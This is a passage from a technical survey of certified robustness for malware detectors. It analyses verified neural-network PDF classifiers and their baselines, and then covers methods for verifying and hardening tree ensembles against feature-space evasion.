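With plain intervals, the malicious score is at least 0 and the benign score at most 2.5, so the margin is at least −2.5. This worst case is impossible because h would have to be 0 in one score and 2 in the other. The symbolic method first subtracts the two scores, leaving h − 0.5, then uses the lower line, h ≥ ⅔z, whose smallest value is −⅔ at x₂ = 1. The margin is therefore at least −1.17. The true minimum is −0.5, which the attacker reaches by inserting the metadata.

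The weight of −3 on the metadata makes this evasion possible. Training raises it towards zero because that improves the worst case. Suppose it reaches −1 while the other weights stay the same.

| | Weight −3 | Weight −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of z | −1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Lower bound on margin, plain intervals | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Lower bound on margin, symbolic intervals | −1.17 | 0.5 |
| True smallest margin | −0.5 | 0.5 |
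| Ordinary loss | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Loss at the symbolic bound | 1.44 | 0.47 |

The losses use the standard two-class formula, log(1 + e^(−margin)). With a weight of −1, z never becomes negative, so the symbolic bound is exact and certifies the file, which plain intervals still cannot do.

The certificate introduces a false positive. A benign PDF that contains both a script and metadata has x₁ = x₂ = 1. The original network classified it as benign, but the new one classifies it as malicious. A better training method couldn't prevent this error, because the certificate requires the network to classify every file with these two features as malicious. The network would need more features to distinguish the benign PDF from the edited malware.

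### Training only on attacks that were found

Adversarial training also tries to minimise the worst-case loss, but it estimates that loss from particular attacks. This would make no difference in the two-feature example, where there is only one insertion to try, but under /Root/Pages there are far too many to try them all. Chen and colleagues trained their adversarial models with whole subtrees inserted or deleted, so partial insertions never appeared in training.

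A model trained on malware with one whole subtree inserted detected only 9.57% of the malicious test files when a gradient attack could insert any part of one subtree, including insertions left out of training. The verified model trained for property B detected 99.97% under the same attack. For 99.77% of the files, the analysis proved that no such insertion could evade detection by this model.

### The data and the seven verified models

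The PDFs come from Contagio, a public malware collection whose files date from 2013 or earlier. The training set has 6,896 malicious and 6,296 benign files, and the test set has 3,448 malicious and 2,698 benign ones. Certified accuracy covers only 3,416 of the malicious test files, because the parser could not process the other 32 and the researchers could not construct the regions for them.

Every neural network in the comparison has two hidden layers of 200 units. Chen and colleagues chose neural networks because methods for verified training already existed for them. They built seven verified models and named each after the properties used to train it. To train a model for more than one property, they mixed small batches of files for each property with batches that trained for ordinary accuracy. The table lists the models in order of false positive rate. All figures are percentages, and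 the last five columns give certified accuracy.

| Model | Clean accuracy | False positive rate | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust A | 99.84 | 0.33 | 99.77 | 0 | 89.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust A+B | 99.74 | 0.56 | 99.68 | 91.86 | 85.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust B | 99.72 | 0.59 | 46.43 | 99.77 | 1.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust C | 99.54 | 1.04 | 99.94 | 0 | 99.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust A+B+E | 99.15 | 1.89 | 99.03 | 99.00 | 58.58 | 88.96 | 88.99 |
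| Robust E | 99.14 | 1.93 | 62.68 | 91.86 | 6.12 | 99.21 | 99.21 |
| Robust D | 98.96 | 2.30 | 18.00 | 92.21 | 9.84 | 99.91 | 99.91 |

Robust A+B, the main model, averages 92.27% across properties A, B and C, although the researchers never trained it for C. It scores zero on D and E, and including them would lower the average to 55.4%. A gradient attack evaded the model on every file under both D and E, so loose bounds alone do not explain the zeros.

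The certified result for insertion (property B) is 91.86%. The paper's conclusion gives 99.68% and 85.28% as the results for insertion and deletion, but both are for deletion. The classifier still labeled 99.97% of the files correctly under a gradient attack limited to property B, so about 8% have neither a certificate against insertion nor a known evasion that uses it.

Some figures for property B are lower than the proofs support. Property E allows every insertion that B allows, so a certificate for E also covers B. Robust E has certificates for E on 99.21% of the files, so its certified accuracy for B must be at least 99.21%, rather than the reported 91.86%. For the same reason, the figure for Robust D should be at least 99.91%. The symbolic bounds were evidently looser on some of the smaller regions than on the larger ones containing them.

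Training against insertions alone makes a classifier more vulnerable to deletions. Robust B is certified against one-subtree deletions on 46.43% of the files, compared with 90.25% for an ordinary network. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between training goals, which may come from the structure of the files. A network can withstand deletions by treating a sparse PDF as suspicious, but insertions then make the malware look normal. To withstand insertions, it has to rely on paths that the malware contains, and deletions can remove those. Robust A+B has to find evidence that remains after either kind of edit.

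### The twelve baselines

The baselines are an ordinary neural network, five adversarially trained networks, two ensembles and four monotonic tree models. The columns are the same as before.

| Model | Clean accuracy | False positive rate | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.95 | 0.07 | 90.25 | 0 | 49.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial A | 99.95 | 0.07 | 99.24 | 0 | 84.20 | 0 | 0 |
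| Adversarial B | 99.95 | 0.07 | 85.50 | 0 | 38.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial C | 99.93 | 0.11 | 99.21 | 0 | 88.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial D | 99.93 | 0.11 | 93.47 | 0 | 50.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial A+B | 99.92 | 0.15 | 98.51 | 0 | 87.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble A+B | 99.87 | 0.26 | 97.22 | 99.97 | 7.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble D | 99.95 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monotonic, 10 trees | 98.91 | 1.89 | 5.74 | 98.91 | 0 | 98.91 | 98.91 |
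| Monotonic, 100 trees | 99.04 | 1.78 | 7.67 | 99.04 | 0 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
| Monotonic, 1,000 trees | 99.06 | 1.78 | 8.78 | 99.06 | 0 | 99.06 | 99.06 |
| Monotonic, 2,000 trees | 99.06 | 1.78 | 8.78 | 99.06 | 0 | 99.06 | 99.06 |

For deletions, adversarial training does almost as well as verified training. On property A, Adversarial A reaches 99.24% certified accuracy with the same false positive rate as the ordinary network, while Robust A reaches 99.77% but has a higher false positive rate. On property C, Adversarial A+B has slightly higher certified accuracy than Robust A+B. A malicious PDF with four or five small subtrees offers few possible deletions, so training on whole-subtree deletions may represent the others well enough. Verified training helps much more with insertions, for which none of the adversarial models has any certificates.

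Ensemble A+B appears to beat the main model on property B, with 99.97% certified accuracy and fewer false positives. It makes copies of a PDF, each with one whole subtree deleted, and labels the PDF malicious if its base network flags any copy. Chen and colleagues use the ensemble's accuracy on malicious files as its certified accuracy for B, reasoning that an insertion into one subtree cannot change the verdict.

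This doesn't follow from the design the paper describes. Suppose the base network flags only the copy without subtree P, and the attacker inserts content into subtree Q. The copy without Q is unchanged and still looks benign. The copy without P now contains the inserted content, so it may look benign too. The verdict is guaranteed to survive only if the base network flags the copy without Q for every subtree Q the attacker could choose. The ensemble's true certified accuracy may still be high, but confirming the 99.97% figure requires checking this condition separately.

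The monotonic models have strong guarantees against insertions but very few certificates against deletions.

### Why the distances are small

A security classifier needs a very low false positive rate because most of the files it checks are harmless. A scanner that checks a million benign PDFs raises 700 false alarms at the ordinary network's rate of 0.07%, 5,600 at 0.56%, and 23,000 at Robust D's rate of 2.30%.

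Chen and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to retrain a classifier on evasive variants of the Contagio malware, which raised the false positive rate to as much as 85%. A similar attempt on Android malware raised it to 67%. Evasive files often imitate harmless ones, so a classifier that has to flag every variant ends up flagging many benign files too. Limiting the distance keeps the variants closer to the original malware.

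The results support this choice. The false positive rates correspond to the following numbers of benign test files out of 2,698.

| Model | Benign files called malicious |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2 |
| Robust A | 9 |
| Robust A+B | 15 |
| Robust B | 16 |
| Robust C | 28 |
| Robust A+B+E | 51 |
| Robust E | 52 |
| Robust D | 62 |

Training against insertion raises false alarms more than training against deletion at the same distance, and a larger distance raises them further for both. Properties D and E, which allow insertion almost everywhere, lead to the most false alarms. The counts are small, though. Robust B and Robust A+B differ by a single file, so the test set is too small to determine which has the lower rate.

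### Edits outside the properties

None of the five properties allows insertion and deletion together. Chen and colleagues leave out replacement because many replacements combine the two, but separate certificates for insertion and deletion don't cover the combination. Suppose a file has a margin of 3, and deletions in one subtree and insertions in another can each lower it by up to 2. Neither kind of edit alone can change the verdict, but both together could reduce the margin to −1.

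The same gap applies to attacks that move an exploit. A PDF can run a script from several places, including /Root/OpenAction/JS and /Root/Pages/Kids/AA. Moving the script from one to the other deletes paths in one subtree and inserts paths in another. Robust A+B's insertion and deletion properties each allow only one kind of edit, so strictly neither covers such a move, although the paper describes them as covering it. The move may well fail to evade the classifier in practice, but the certificates don't prove that it will.

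The method could cover these edits by letting every input in two chosen subtrees range from 0 to 1. The 42 subtrees form 861 pairs, so each file would need about 20 times as many regions as property B requires. False alarms would probably be the greater problem. Most of these malicious PDFs have only a few subtrees, so an attacker who could rewrite any two of them could make the file resemble many harmless ones.

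References between objects cause another difficulty. The tree keeps only the shortest path to each object, so adding a reference in one subtree can create a shorter path to an object in another, and the object's old paths may then disappear. The insertion would then also act as a deletion elsewhere in the tree. The certificate remains correct for the trees it covers, but the attacker's single edit no longer has a distance of one.

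All these guarantees also assume that the detector's parser finds the same objects as the victim's PDF reader. Malicious PDFs often have formatting errors that a reader tolerates but a parser does not. In *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried six common parsers on two PDF collections and recorded between 238 and 5,971 failures per parser. Poppler, which Hidost uses to extract its paths, failed 632 times. The Python parser pdfrw failed 4,640 times, although Chen and colleagues used a modified version that handles more malformed files. When extraction fails completely, the classifier has no features, so the certificate cannot apply.

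Attackers can also disguise names, because PDF syntax allows a character to be written as a numerical code. For example, /#55RI means the same as /URI. Liu and colleagues point out that this prevents tools based on Hidost's paths from extracting the right paths. Disguising a path therefore changes the classifier's input in the same way as deleting it. A certificate for property A should cover disguised names within a single subtree, provided the new name doesn't match another feature. An attacker who disguises names throughout the file can make changes that neither deletion property covers.

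Each certificate also covers only changes to a particular malicious PDF. An attacker who adds an exploit to a harmless document may produce a file too different from any of the certified PDFs to be covered.

### The verified model on newer PDFs

Liu and colleagues tested the published version of Robust A+B+E on a newer set of about 21,000 malicious and 24,000 benign PDFs. The benign files came from GitHub, the PDF Association and a collection of US government documents, and included bills, books and interactive forms.

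| Test files | Accuracy | Malware detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contagio | 99.15% | 99.97% | 1.89% |
| Newer collection | 85.15% | 97.04% | 25.28% |

The model still detects most malware, but it misclassifies about a quarter of the benign files as malicious. Liu and colleagues suggest that benign PDFs have changed faster than malicious ones and that robust training puts too much weight on catching altered malware. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish between them because it doesn't include an ordinary network with the same features and training data. It also provides little evidence about Robust A+B, whose false positive rate on Contagio was less than a third of the tested model's.

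Path features don't necessarily become outdated quickly. *TESSERACT* (2024), which examines bias in malware experiments, trained a random forest on Hidost features from four weeks of PDFs and tested it on the next ten weeks. The full set contained nearly 1.57 million files from 2012. Performance was stable except for small dips in two of the ten test weeks, though the paper acknowledges that ten weeks may have been too short for much change to appear. The newer collection tests a much longer gap and a different mix of sources.

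Liu and colleagues propose a different classifier, which represents a PDF as a graph of objects and uses a language model to describe each object. Their best locally run version has a false positive rate of 4.77% on the newer collection, but they had trained its language model on those PDFs, without labels. A version whose language model was trained only on Contagio has a rate of 8.60%, still about a third of the verified model's rate. Neither version has a certificate, so the only evidence of their robustness comes from the attacks that Liu and colleagues tried.

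Applying Chen and colleagues' method to such a classifier would be difficult because the bounds would have to pass through a language model and a graph network, and the attacker could change the number of objects in the graph. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, says that until very recently bound-based methods could handle only a few types of network. It describes interval propagation as the more general of the two main approaches. The other, convex relaxation, bounds outputs with linear constraints and usually gives tighter bounds. The 2026 paper on adversarial distillation says that all recent leading methods for certified training rely on interval propagation at their core. Retraining the PDF network with one of these methods would be a simpler next step, since the network's 3,514 inputs and two hidden layers already suit this kind of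 analysis.

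## Verifying and hardening tree ensembles

Yizheng Chen and colleagues' PDF classifier is a neural network, but many malware detectors that work from extracted features use boosted trees. Boosting adds trees one at a time, training each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Joyce and colleagues used LightGBM to train such a detector on EMBER2024. It has 500 trees with 64 leaves each and detected 94.48% of the malicious test files at a false positive rate of 1%.

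The methods that certify neural networks don't apply directly to trees, because a tree's output changes only in jumps, when a feature crosses a threshold. A proof therefore has to establish which thresholds an attacker can cross at the same time.

Researchers have tested most of the methods below on images, spam or general benchmark data. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) also reports certified accuracy on malware.

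### A leaf is a box of feature values

Each split in a tree compares one feature with a threshold and sends the file left or right. The file eventually reaches a leaf, which holds a label or a score. Suppose features are scaled from 0 to 1, and the path to a leaf requires a file size above 0.2 and at most 0.6, and an entropy above 0.7. Every file that meets these conditions reaches this leaf, so the leaf corresponds to a box of feature values, with no limits on features that the path doesn't test.

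To move a file into a leaf's box, an attacker has to change only the features that lie outside it, each by its distance to the nearest side. For a single tree, the verifier can therefore easily find the smallest change that evades detection by calculating the distance from a malicious file to every benign leaf and taking the minimum. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Hongge Chen, Huan Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that one pass through the tree is enough.

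Researchers working on trees measure the size of a change in four ways. L0 is the number of features changed, L1 is the total size of the changes, L2 is the straight-line distance used in Gaussian smoothing, and L∞ is the largest change to any one feature. An L∞ radius of 0.1 covers an attacker who changes every feature at once, each by up to 0.1.

### Three trees worked by hand

Consider an ensemble of three trees with two leaves each, which decides by majority vote:

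- Tree 1 votes malicious if x₁ is above 0.45.
- Tree 2 votes malicious if x₁ is at most 0.60.
- Tree 3 votes malicious if x₂ is above 0.20.

A malicious file has x₁ = 0.50 and x₂ = 0.40, so all three trees vote malicious. The attacker has to change two votes. Six of the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of leaves are possible, since the other two would need x₁ to be both at most 0.45 and above 0.60.

| x₁ | x₂ | Malicious votes | Smallest L∞ change |
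|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.45, up to 0.60 | above 0.20 | 3 | 0 |
| up to 0.45 | above 0.20 | 2 | 0.05 |
| above 0.60 | above 0.20 | 2 | just over 0.10 |
| above 0.45, up to 0.60 | up to 0.20 | 2 | 0.20 |
| up to 0.45 | up to 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| above 0.60 | up to 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |

The last two rows are evasions, so the smallest evading change is 0.20. Under L1, the attacker does better by lowering x₁ than by raising it, because the changes total 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 instead of just over 0.30.

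The votes of trees 1 and 2 are the easiest to change separately, but no file can change both. A verifier that added up each tree's worst result would still count two benign votes at any radius above 0.10, so it would stop certifying the file there, at half the true distance.

### Why large ensembles are hard to verify

The EMBER2024 detector has 64^500 combinations of leaves, or more than 10^903. Conflicting thresholds rule out many, but a verifier still has to find the worst of those that remain. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves that this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the ensemble.

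Their proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a tree ensemble, with one tree for each clause of the puzzle. A clause has three conditions on true-or-false variables, and a solution must satisfy at least one condition in every clause. If there are 13 clauses, a tree's score is −13 when all three of its conditions fail and +1 otherwise. An input that satisfies every clause scores 13, while an input that fails any clause scores at most 12 − 13 = −1. Finding any input with a positive score therefore solves the puzzle. The argument doesn't involve distance, so it also applies to properties proved for all inputs.

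According to Calzavara and colleagues, later work found that the difficulty largely remains even when every tree has only one split. The exception is L∞, because each of these trees depends on a single feature and an L∞ limit lets the attacker choose the worst value of each feature separately, as in the example above. Ordinary trees test several features on one path, so this shortcut doesn't work for them.

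### Finding the exact smallest evasion

Hard problems in general can still have manageable cases. Kantchelian and colleagues express the search for an evasion as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables can take only whole values. The program works as follows:

1. One variable for each threshold test records whether the altered file passes it. Constraints exclude contradictions, such as a value below 0.45 that is not below 0.60.
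2. One variable for each leaf records whether the file reaches it. Exactly one leaf per tree is active, and it has to agree with the tests on its path.
3. Another constraint requires the active leaves' scores to add up to the opposite verdict.
4. The solver minimises the distance to the original file, which it can calculate from the thresholds that the altered file crosses.

If the solver finishes, it has found an attack and proved that no closer one exists. The distance to that attack is the exact limit of any certificate for that file. An analyst can add constraints to exclude impossible feature lists, for example by requiring exactly one of several mutually exclusive features to be present.

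The experiments use images of handwritten 2s and 6s from the MNIST dataset. Boosted trees misclassified 0.25% of the test images, and a random forest, which averages independently trained trees, misclassified 0.20%. But on 100 images that all seven models classified correctly, the two tree ensembles were the easiest to evade under all four distances. Kantchelian and colleagues could search only approximately for evasions of a neural network and one other model, so the comparison may overstate the robustness of those two.

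They also tried to harden the boosted trees. Before adding each tree, they altered up to 28 pixels in every training image to make the current model's score as wrong as possible, then trained the next tree on the original and altered images. Over 1,000 rounds, this produced more than 11 million altered images. The hardened model's test error was 0.20%, and evading it required changing more pixels than evading any other model in the comparison.

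But under L1, L2 and L∞, the hardened model was easier to evade than the original. Training against changes to a few pixels had made it more sensitive to small changes spread over many. The result for changed pixels is also unproven, because the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine. The reported evasions are the best found within an hour, and closer ones may exist.

### Faster bounds from overlapping leaves

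A certificate needs only a lower bound on the size of the smallest evasion, and Hongge Chen and colleagues can often prove one slightly below the exact value much faster. They treat the leaves as points in a graph and connect two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) relates this graph to the ensemble's output by explaining that a single input can reach a set of leaves, one from each tree, exactly when the leaves all connect to one another, forming a clique.

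Checking leaves in pairs is enough to show that they all overlap, because each leaf is a box. A box covers an interval on each feature. If every pair of intervals overlaps, all of them extend past the point where the last one begins, so they share the values just beyond it. This holds for every feature, so the boxes share a region that is itself a box.

The method uses this fact to combine a few trees at a time:

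1. Discard every leaf whose box an attacker can't reach within the chosen radius.
2. Divide the trees into small groups and find all the cliques in each group.
3. Replace each clique with a single leaf that has the shared box and the sum of the scores.
4. Add up the worst score from every group. If the verdict still holds, the file is certified at this radius. If not, merge the groups further or try a smaller radius.

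In the three-tree example, grouping trees 1 and 2 shows that at least one of them always votes malicious. Tree 3 also votes malicious after any change below 0.20, so at least two of the three trees do. The grouped bound therefore certifies every change below 0.20, which is the true limit.

In a large ensemble, there may be no single input that produces the worst case for every group, so the certified radius can be smaller than the true radius, but never larger. Merging groups repeatedly would eventually give the exact radius, but the running time can grow exponentially.

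Hongge Chen and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets, none of them malware. The table reports average L∞ distances for four of these, with features scaled from 0 to 1. HIGGS contains physics measurements. The hardened models use robust splits, which are explained in the next part.

| Data and training | Trees | Clean accuracy | Exact smallest evasion | Certified radius | Time, exact | Time, bound |
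|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web spam, ordinary | 100 | 99.2% | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47.2 s | 0.40 s |
| Web spam, hardened | 100 | 98.3% | 0.015 | 0.011 | 83.7 s | 0.35 s |
| Digits 2 and 6, ordinary | 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.057 | 0.046 | 23.0 s | 0.59 s |
| Digits 2 and 6, hardened | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.313 | 0.308 | 91.5 s | 3.68 s |
| All ten digits, ordinary | 200 | 98.0% | 0.011 | 0.011 | 367 s | 5.14 s |
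| All ten digits, hardened | 200 | 98.0% | 0.264 | 0.253 | 615 s | 12.6 s |
| HIGGS, ordinary | 300 | 76.0% | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.29 s |
| HIGGS, hardened | 300 | 70.9% | 0.0084 | 0.0063 | 59 min | 1.41 s |

The times are per example and cover a search over ten radii. For the full digit set and HIGGS, the exact results come from 50 examples instead of 500.

The bounds range from about two thirds of the exact distance to all of it. A variant that also checks overlaps between neighbouring groups raised the radius for the ordinary HIGGS model from 0.0022 to 0.0023, but took 22 seconds instead of 1.29. The hardened model on all ten digits has a certified accuracy of 78% at a radius of 0.2.

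With ordinary training, the spam detector classifies 99.2% of unaltered examples correctly, but changes of less than a thousandth of each feature's range are enough, on average, to evade it. Hardening increases the average change needed about twentyfold and lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Choosing a split for its worst case

Ordinary decision tree training tries many features and thresholds for each split and keeps the combination that best separates the two classes. *Robust decision trees against adversarial examples* (Chen, Zhang, Boning and Hsieh, 2019) changes this step. Its method assumes an attacker can move training examples across the threshold, within a set limit, and keeps the split that works best after the most damaging moves.

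Yizheng Chen, Shiqi Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with six training examples in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019). The following numbers reproduce the pattern of those examples. Four benign files have feature values of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.62, and two malicious files have values of 0.70 and 0.95. An attacker can raise the feature by up to 0.10 or lower it by up to 0.20.

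Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.66, which separates the classes perfectly. But the benign file at 0.62 can rise to 0.72 and the malicious file at 0.70 can fall to 0.50, so both can cross it. A threshold of 0.41 misclassifies the benign file at 0.62, but no file can cross it.

| | Threshold 0.66 | Threshold 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| Files on the correct side, no attack | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Files on the correct side, worst case | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
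| Gain, no attack | 0.444 | 0.222 |
| Gain, worst case | 0.028 | 0.222 |

The gain is how much a split reduces the mixing of classes, measured here by Gini impurity. Gini impurity is the chance that two random draws from a group, with replacement, belong to different classes. Ordinary training selects the split at 0.66 because its gain without an attack, 0.444, is higher. Robust training selects the split at 0.41 because its worst-case gain is higher.

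With malware, an attacker would normally change the feature values of malicious files only. Each threshold would then leave one error in the worst case, a missed malicious file at 0.66 and a false alarm at 0.41. The robust split at 0.41 would still have the higher worst-case gain, 0.222 against 0.178, so training would choose the threshold that leaves the false alarm.

If n files are within reach of the threshold, they can end up on its two sides in 2^n ways, so the worst case gets harder to find as n grows. Yizheng Chen and colleagues go through these files one at a time and put each on whichever side makes the split worse. This doesn't always find the worst case, but it found a worse case than the 2019 method's shortcuts did in 88% to nearly 100% of the splits they compared, depending on the dataset.

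They tested boosted trees on four benchmark datasets, which again included no malware. The distances below are averages of the smallest L∞ change needed to evade the model, computed with Kantchelian and colleagues' exact method.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, 2019 splits | Accuracy, newer splits | Distance, ordinary | Distance, 2019 splits | Distance, newer splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
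| Breast cancer cells | 97.81% | 96.35% | 99.27% | 0.219 | 0.329 | 0.441 |
| Genetic sequences | 96.48% | 88.08% | 89.64% | 0.034 | 0.056 | 0.066 |
| Engine misfires (ijcnn1) | 97.91% | 96.03% | 93.65% | 0.027 | 0.033 | 0.046 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 99.30% | 99.30% | 98.59% | 0.061 | 0.313 | 0.332 |

The newer splits are harder to evade on every dataset, but the comparison isn't entirely even. Yizheng Chen and colleagues tuned the attacker's limit used to train their own method but kept the published limits for the 2019 method. On the genetic data, they used 0.035 for theirs and 0.20 for the older one. The 93.65% on the third dataset is also less impressive than it looks, because 90.5% of the test examples belong to one class.

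Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) instead trained boosted trees by optimizing a provable bound. Yizheng Chen and colleagues place this method among those designed for attackers whose changes are limited by an L_p distance, such as L1, L2 or L∞. Such limits treat all features alike.

### Attacker costs for each feature

Yizheng Chen and colleagues point out that it's easier to remove a digital signature from malware than to add one from Microsoft, and easier to add unneeded libraries than to remove libraries the program uses. They therefore set a separate limit for each direction of change, so feature j can take any value from xⱼ − lⱼ to xⱼ + hⱼ. Monotonic trees go further by making increases useless to the attacker.

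To choose the limits, an analyst rates the cost of each increase and each decrease as negligible, low, medium or high. The cost can be money, lost function or a greater risk of detection. Lower-cost changes get wider limits. Training then chooses robust splits as before, but uses these limits instead of a single one.

Their case study covers spam links on Twitter, with 295,870 training examples and 126,802 test examples. The 25 features describe the posting account and the chain of redirections behind each link. Adding another redirection costs a spammer almost nothing, but reducing the geographical distance the chain covers is expensive, because spammers often rely on compromised machines and can't choose where those are.

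The researchers measure robustness as the smallest total cost of an evasion. Their first weighting scheme multiplies the size of a change to a feature by 1 if the feature's cost is negligible, 2 if low and 4 if medium, and it rules out high-cost changes. A budget of 0.1 therefore allows a change of 0.1 to a negligible-cost feature or 0.025 to a medium-cost one. The second scheme uses weights of 1, 2, 3 and 3, so it also allows high-cost changes.

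The table compares the ordinary model, three models trained with the 2019 splits and equal limits, and four of the 19 models trained with cost-based limits. Where four limits appear, they are ordered from negligible to high cost.

| Training limits | Clean accuracy | False positive rate | Average evasion cost, first scheme | Average evasion cost, second scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary) | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 | 0.009 |
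| Equal, 0.03 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Equal, 0.05 | 94.51% | 7.27% | 0.133 | 0.109 |
| Equal, 0.10 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 | 0.133 |
| 0.08, 0.04, 0.02, 0 | 98.24% | 2.05% | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| 0.12, 0.06, 0.03, 0 | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 | 0.078 |
| 0.32, 0.16, 0.08, 0 | 93.85% | 9.62% | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| 0.09, 0.06, 0.03, 0.03 | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 | 0.090 |

The paper's main result is a 10.6-fold increase in evasion cost, from 0.010 to 0.106. The model in the last row has nearly the same evasion cost and raises fewer false alarms. On every measure in the table, it also beats the model with equal limits of 0.03.

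Yizheng Chen and colleagues conclude that cost-based limits give both more robustness and fewer false alarms than equal ones. Their figures support this only for the 0.03 model. The models with equal limits of 0.05 and 0.10 are harder to evade than any of the cost-based models under the first scheme, although their false positive rates of 7.27% and 11.96% would make them impractical for most uses. Cost-based limits provide moderate robustness with far fewer false alarms.

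Wider limits don't reliably help, either. The model trained with limits of 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08 is easier to evade than the one trained with 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02, and it has more than four times as many false alarms. Part of the hardened models' improvement over the ordinary model may come from their size, since they have 150 trees with a maximum depth of 24 and the ordinary model has 30 with a maximum depth of 8.

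### Ensembles restricted for fast verification

Calzavara and colleagues avoid the hard verification problem by restricting which ensembles training can produce. For an attacker who can change any feature by up to k, they require thresholds on the same feature in different trees to be more than 2k apart, and they call an ensemble that meets this condition large-spread. The attacker can then push any given feature across thresholds in at most one tree, so attacks on different trees never conflict.

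In the three-tree example, the thresholds on x₁ are 0.45 and 0.60. They are 0.15 apart, so the ensemble is large-spread for any k below 0.075, but not for k = 0.10.

For a majority vote, verification then takes three steps:

1. For each tree, find the smallest change that reverses its vote.
2. Sort these changes by size and take just enough of the smallest to reverse the majority.
3. Combine their sizes and compare the result with k. For L∞ the combined size is the largest of them, for L0 or L1 it is their sum, and for L2 it is the square root of the sum of their squares.

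The verdict can change only if the combined size is at most k. The answer is exact, and the running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the ensemble.

Training an ensemble to meet the condition is harder. Calzavara and colleagues first train an ordinary random forest with several times as many trees as they need. They found that any two trees in such a forest broke the condition, because the trees reuse the same important features and often the same thresholds. Their program therefore starts with one tree, repeatedly adds the tree that conflicts on the fewest features, and pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. If this fails after a set number of attempts, it discards the new tree. For larger ensembles, it can also divide the trees into groups and give each group its own features.

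The malware dataset, REWEMA, contains 6,271 files, about half of them malicious, with 630 features. The test set is 30% of the files. Certified accuracy here is computed on both malicious and benign files under L∞ perturbations.

| Largest change k | Trees | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, large-spread | Certified accuracy, ordinary | Certified accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
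| 0.005 | 25 | 88% | 88% | 85% | 87% |
| 0.005 | 101 | 98% | 89% | 88% | 89% |
| 0.010 | 25 | 88% | 88% | 83% | 87% |
| 0.010 | 101 | 98% | 89% | 86% | 88% |
| 0.015 | 25 | 88% | 88% | 83% | 85% |
| 0.015 | 101 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |

With 101 trees and k = 0.005, the restriction lowers clean accuracy by nine points and raises certified accuracy by one. Few detector operators would accept that trade. At k = 0.015, it lowers clean accuracy by ten points and raises certified accuracy by ten. The extra trees improve the ordinary model from 88% to 98% but hardly help the restricted one.

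The results for images are much better. On the digits 2 and 6 with 101 trees and k = 0.015, both kinds of ensemble have 99% clean accuracy. Certified accuracy is 94% for the large-spread ensemble and between 62% and 72% for the ordinary one. The second figure is a range because SILVA, the verifier for ordinary trees, timed out after one second on some images. On web spam, the largest limit tested, 0.0006, lowers clean accuracy from 94% to 85% and raises certified accuracy only from 81% to 82%. Many pixels in a digit contain similar information, which may make it easier to spread thresholds across features.

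The evidence for the speed advantage also comes from the digit experiments. CARVE, the verifier for large-spread ensembles, took 129 seconds for the whole test set, or about 0.03 seconds per image. SILVA took 22,220 seconds on the ordinary forest with a limit of two minutes per image, and it couldn't decide the result for 166 images even after ten minutes each. But on REWEMA, SILVA gave the ordinary forests' certified accuracy with no reported uncertainty at one second per file, so these malware models were small enough to verify without the large-spread restriction.

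REWEMA's ensembles decide by majority vote, whereas detectors such as the EMBER2024 model add up unequal scores. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the large-spread condition to boosted models, including those trained with LightGBM. For L∞, the condition still helps because attacks on different trees don't conflict. Every tree can reach its worst leaf at the same time, so adding up the worst scores gives the exact answer. With the other distances, the verifier also has to work out which trees the attacker should target with a limited budget.

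### What these limits mean for malware features

The high certified accuracy of the large-spread models on REWEMA depends partly on which features they use. Calzavara and colleagues found that the ordinary forests relied heavily on a few numerical features, while the large-spread ones gave more weight to categorical and ordinal features. A small change can't turn one category into another. For example, a feature that records whether a program imports a certain function can only be 0 or 1, so an attacker limited to changes of 0.015 can't alter it, even though adding the import may be simple in practice.

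This explains why certified accuracy is almost the same under L1, L2 and L∞ on this dataset. It also means the certificates don't cover some of the easiest edits to an executable. To cover them, the limit for each such feature has to be 1 in the direction the attacker can change it.

Hongge Chen and colleagues' method allows this because it works for a box of any shape. They used it to find pixels that can't change a digit's label on their own, whatever their value. For malware, an analyst could let file size and the byte histogram vary over every value that appended data can produce and hold the other features fixed. A proof for that box would cover all such additions. The proof would probably be stricter than necessary, since the entries in a real histogram must add up to 1 and most combinations of values in the box don't.

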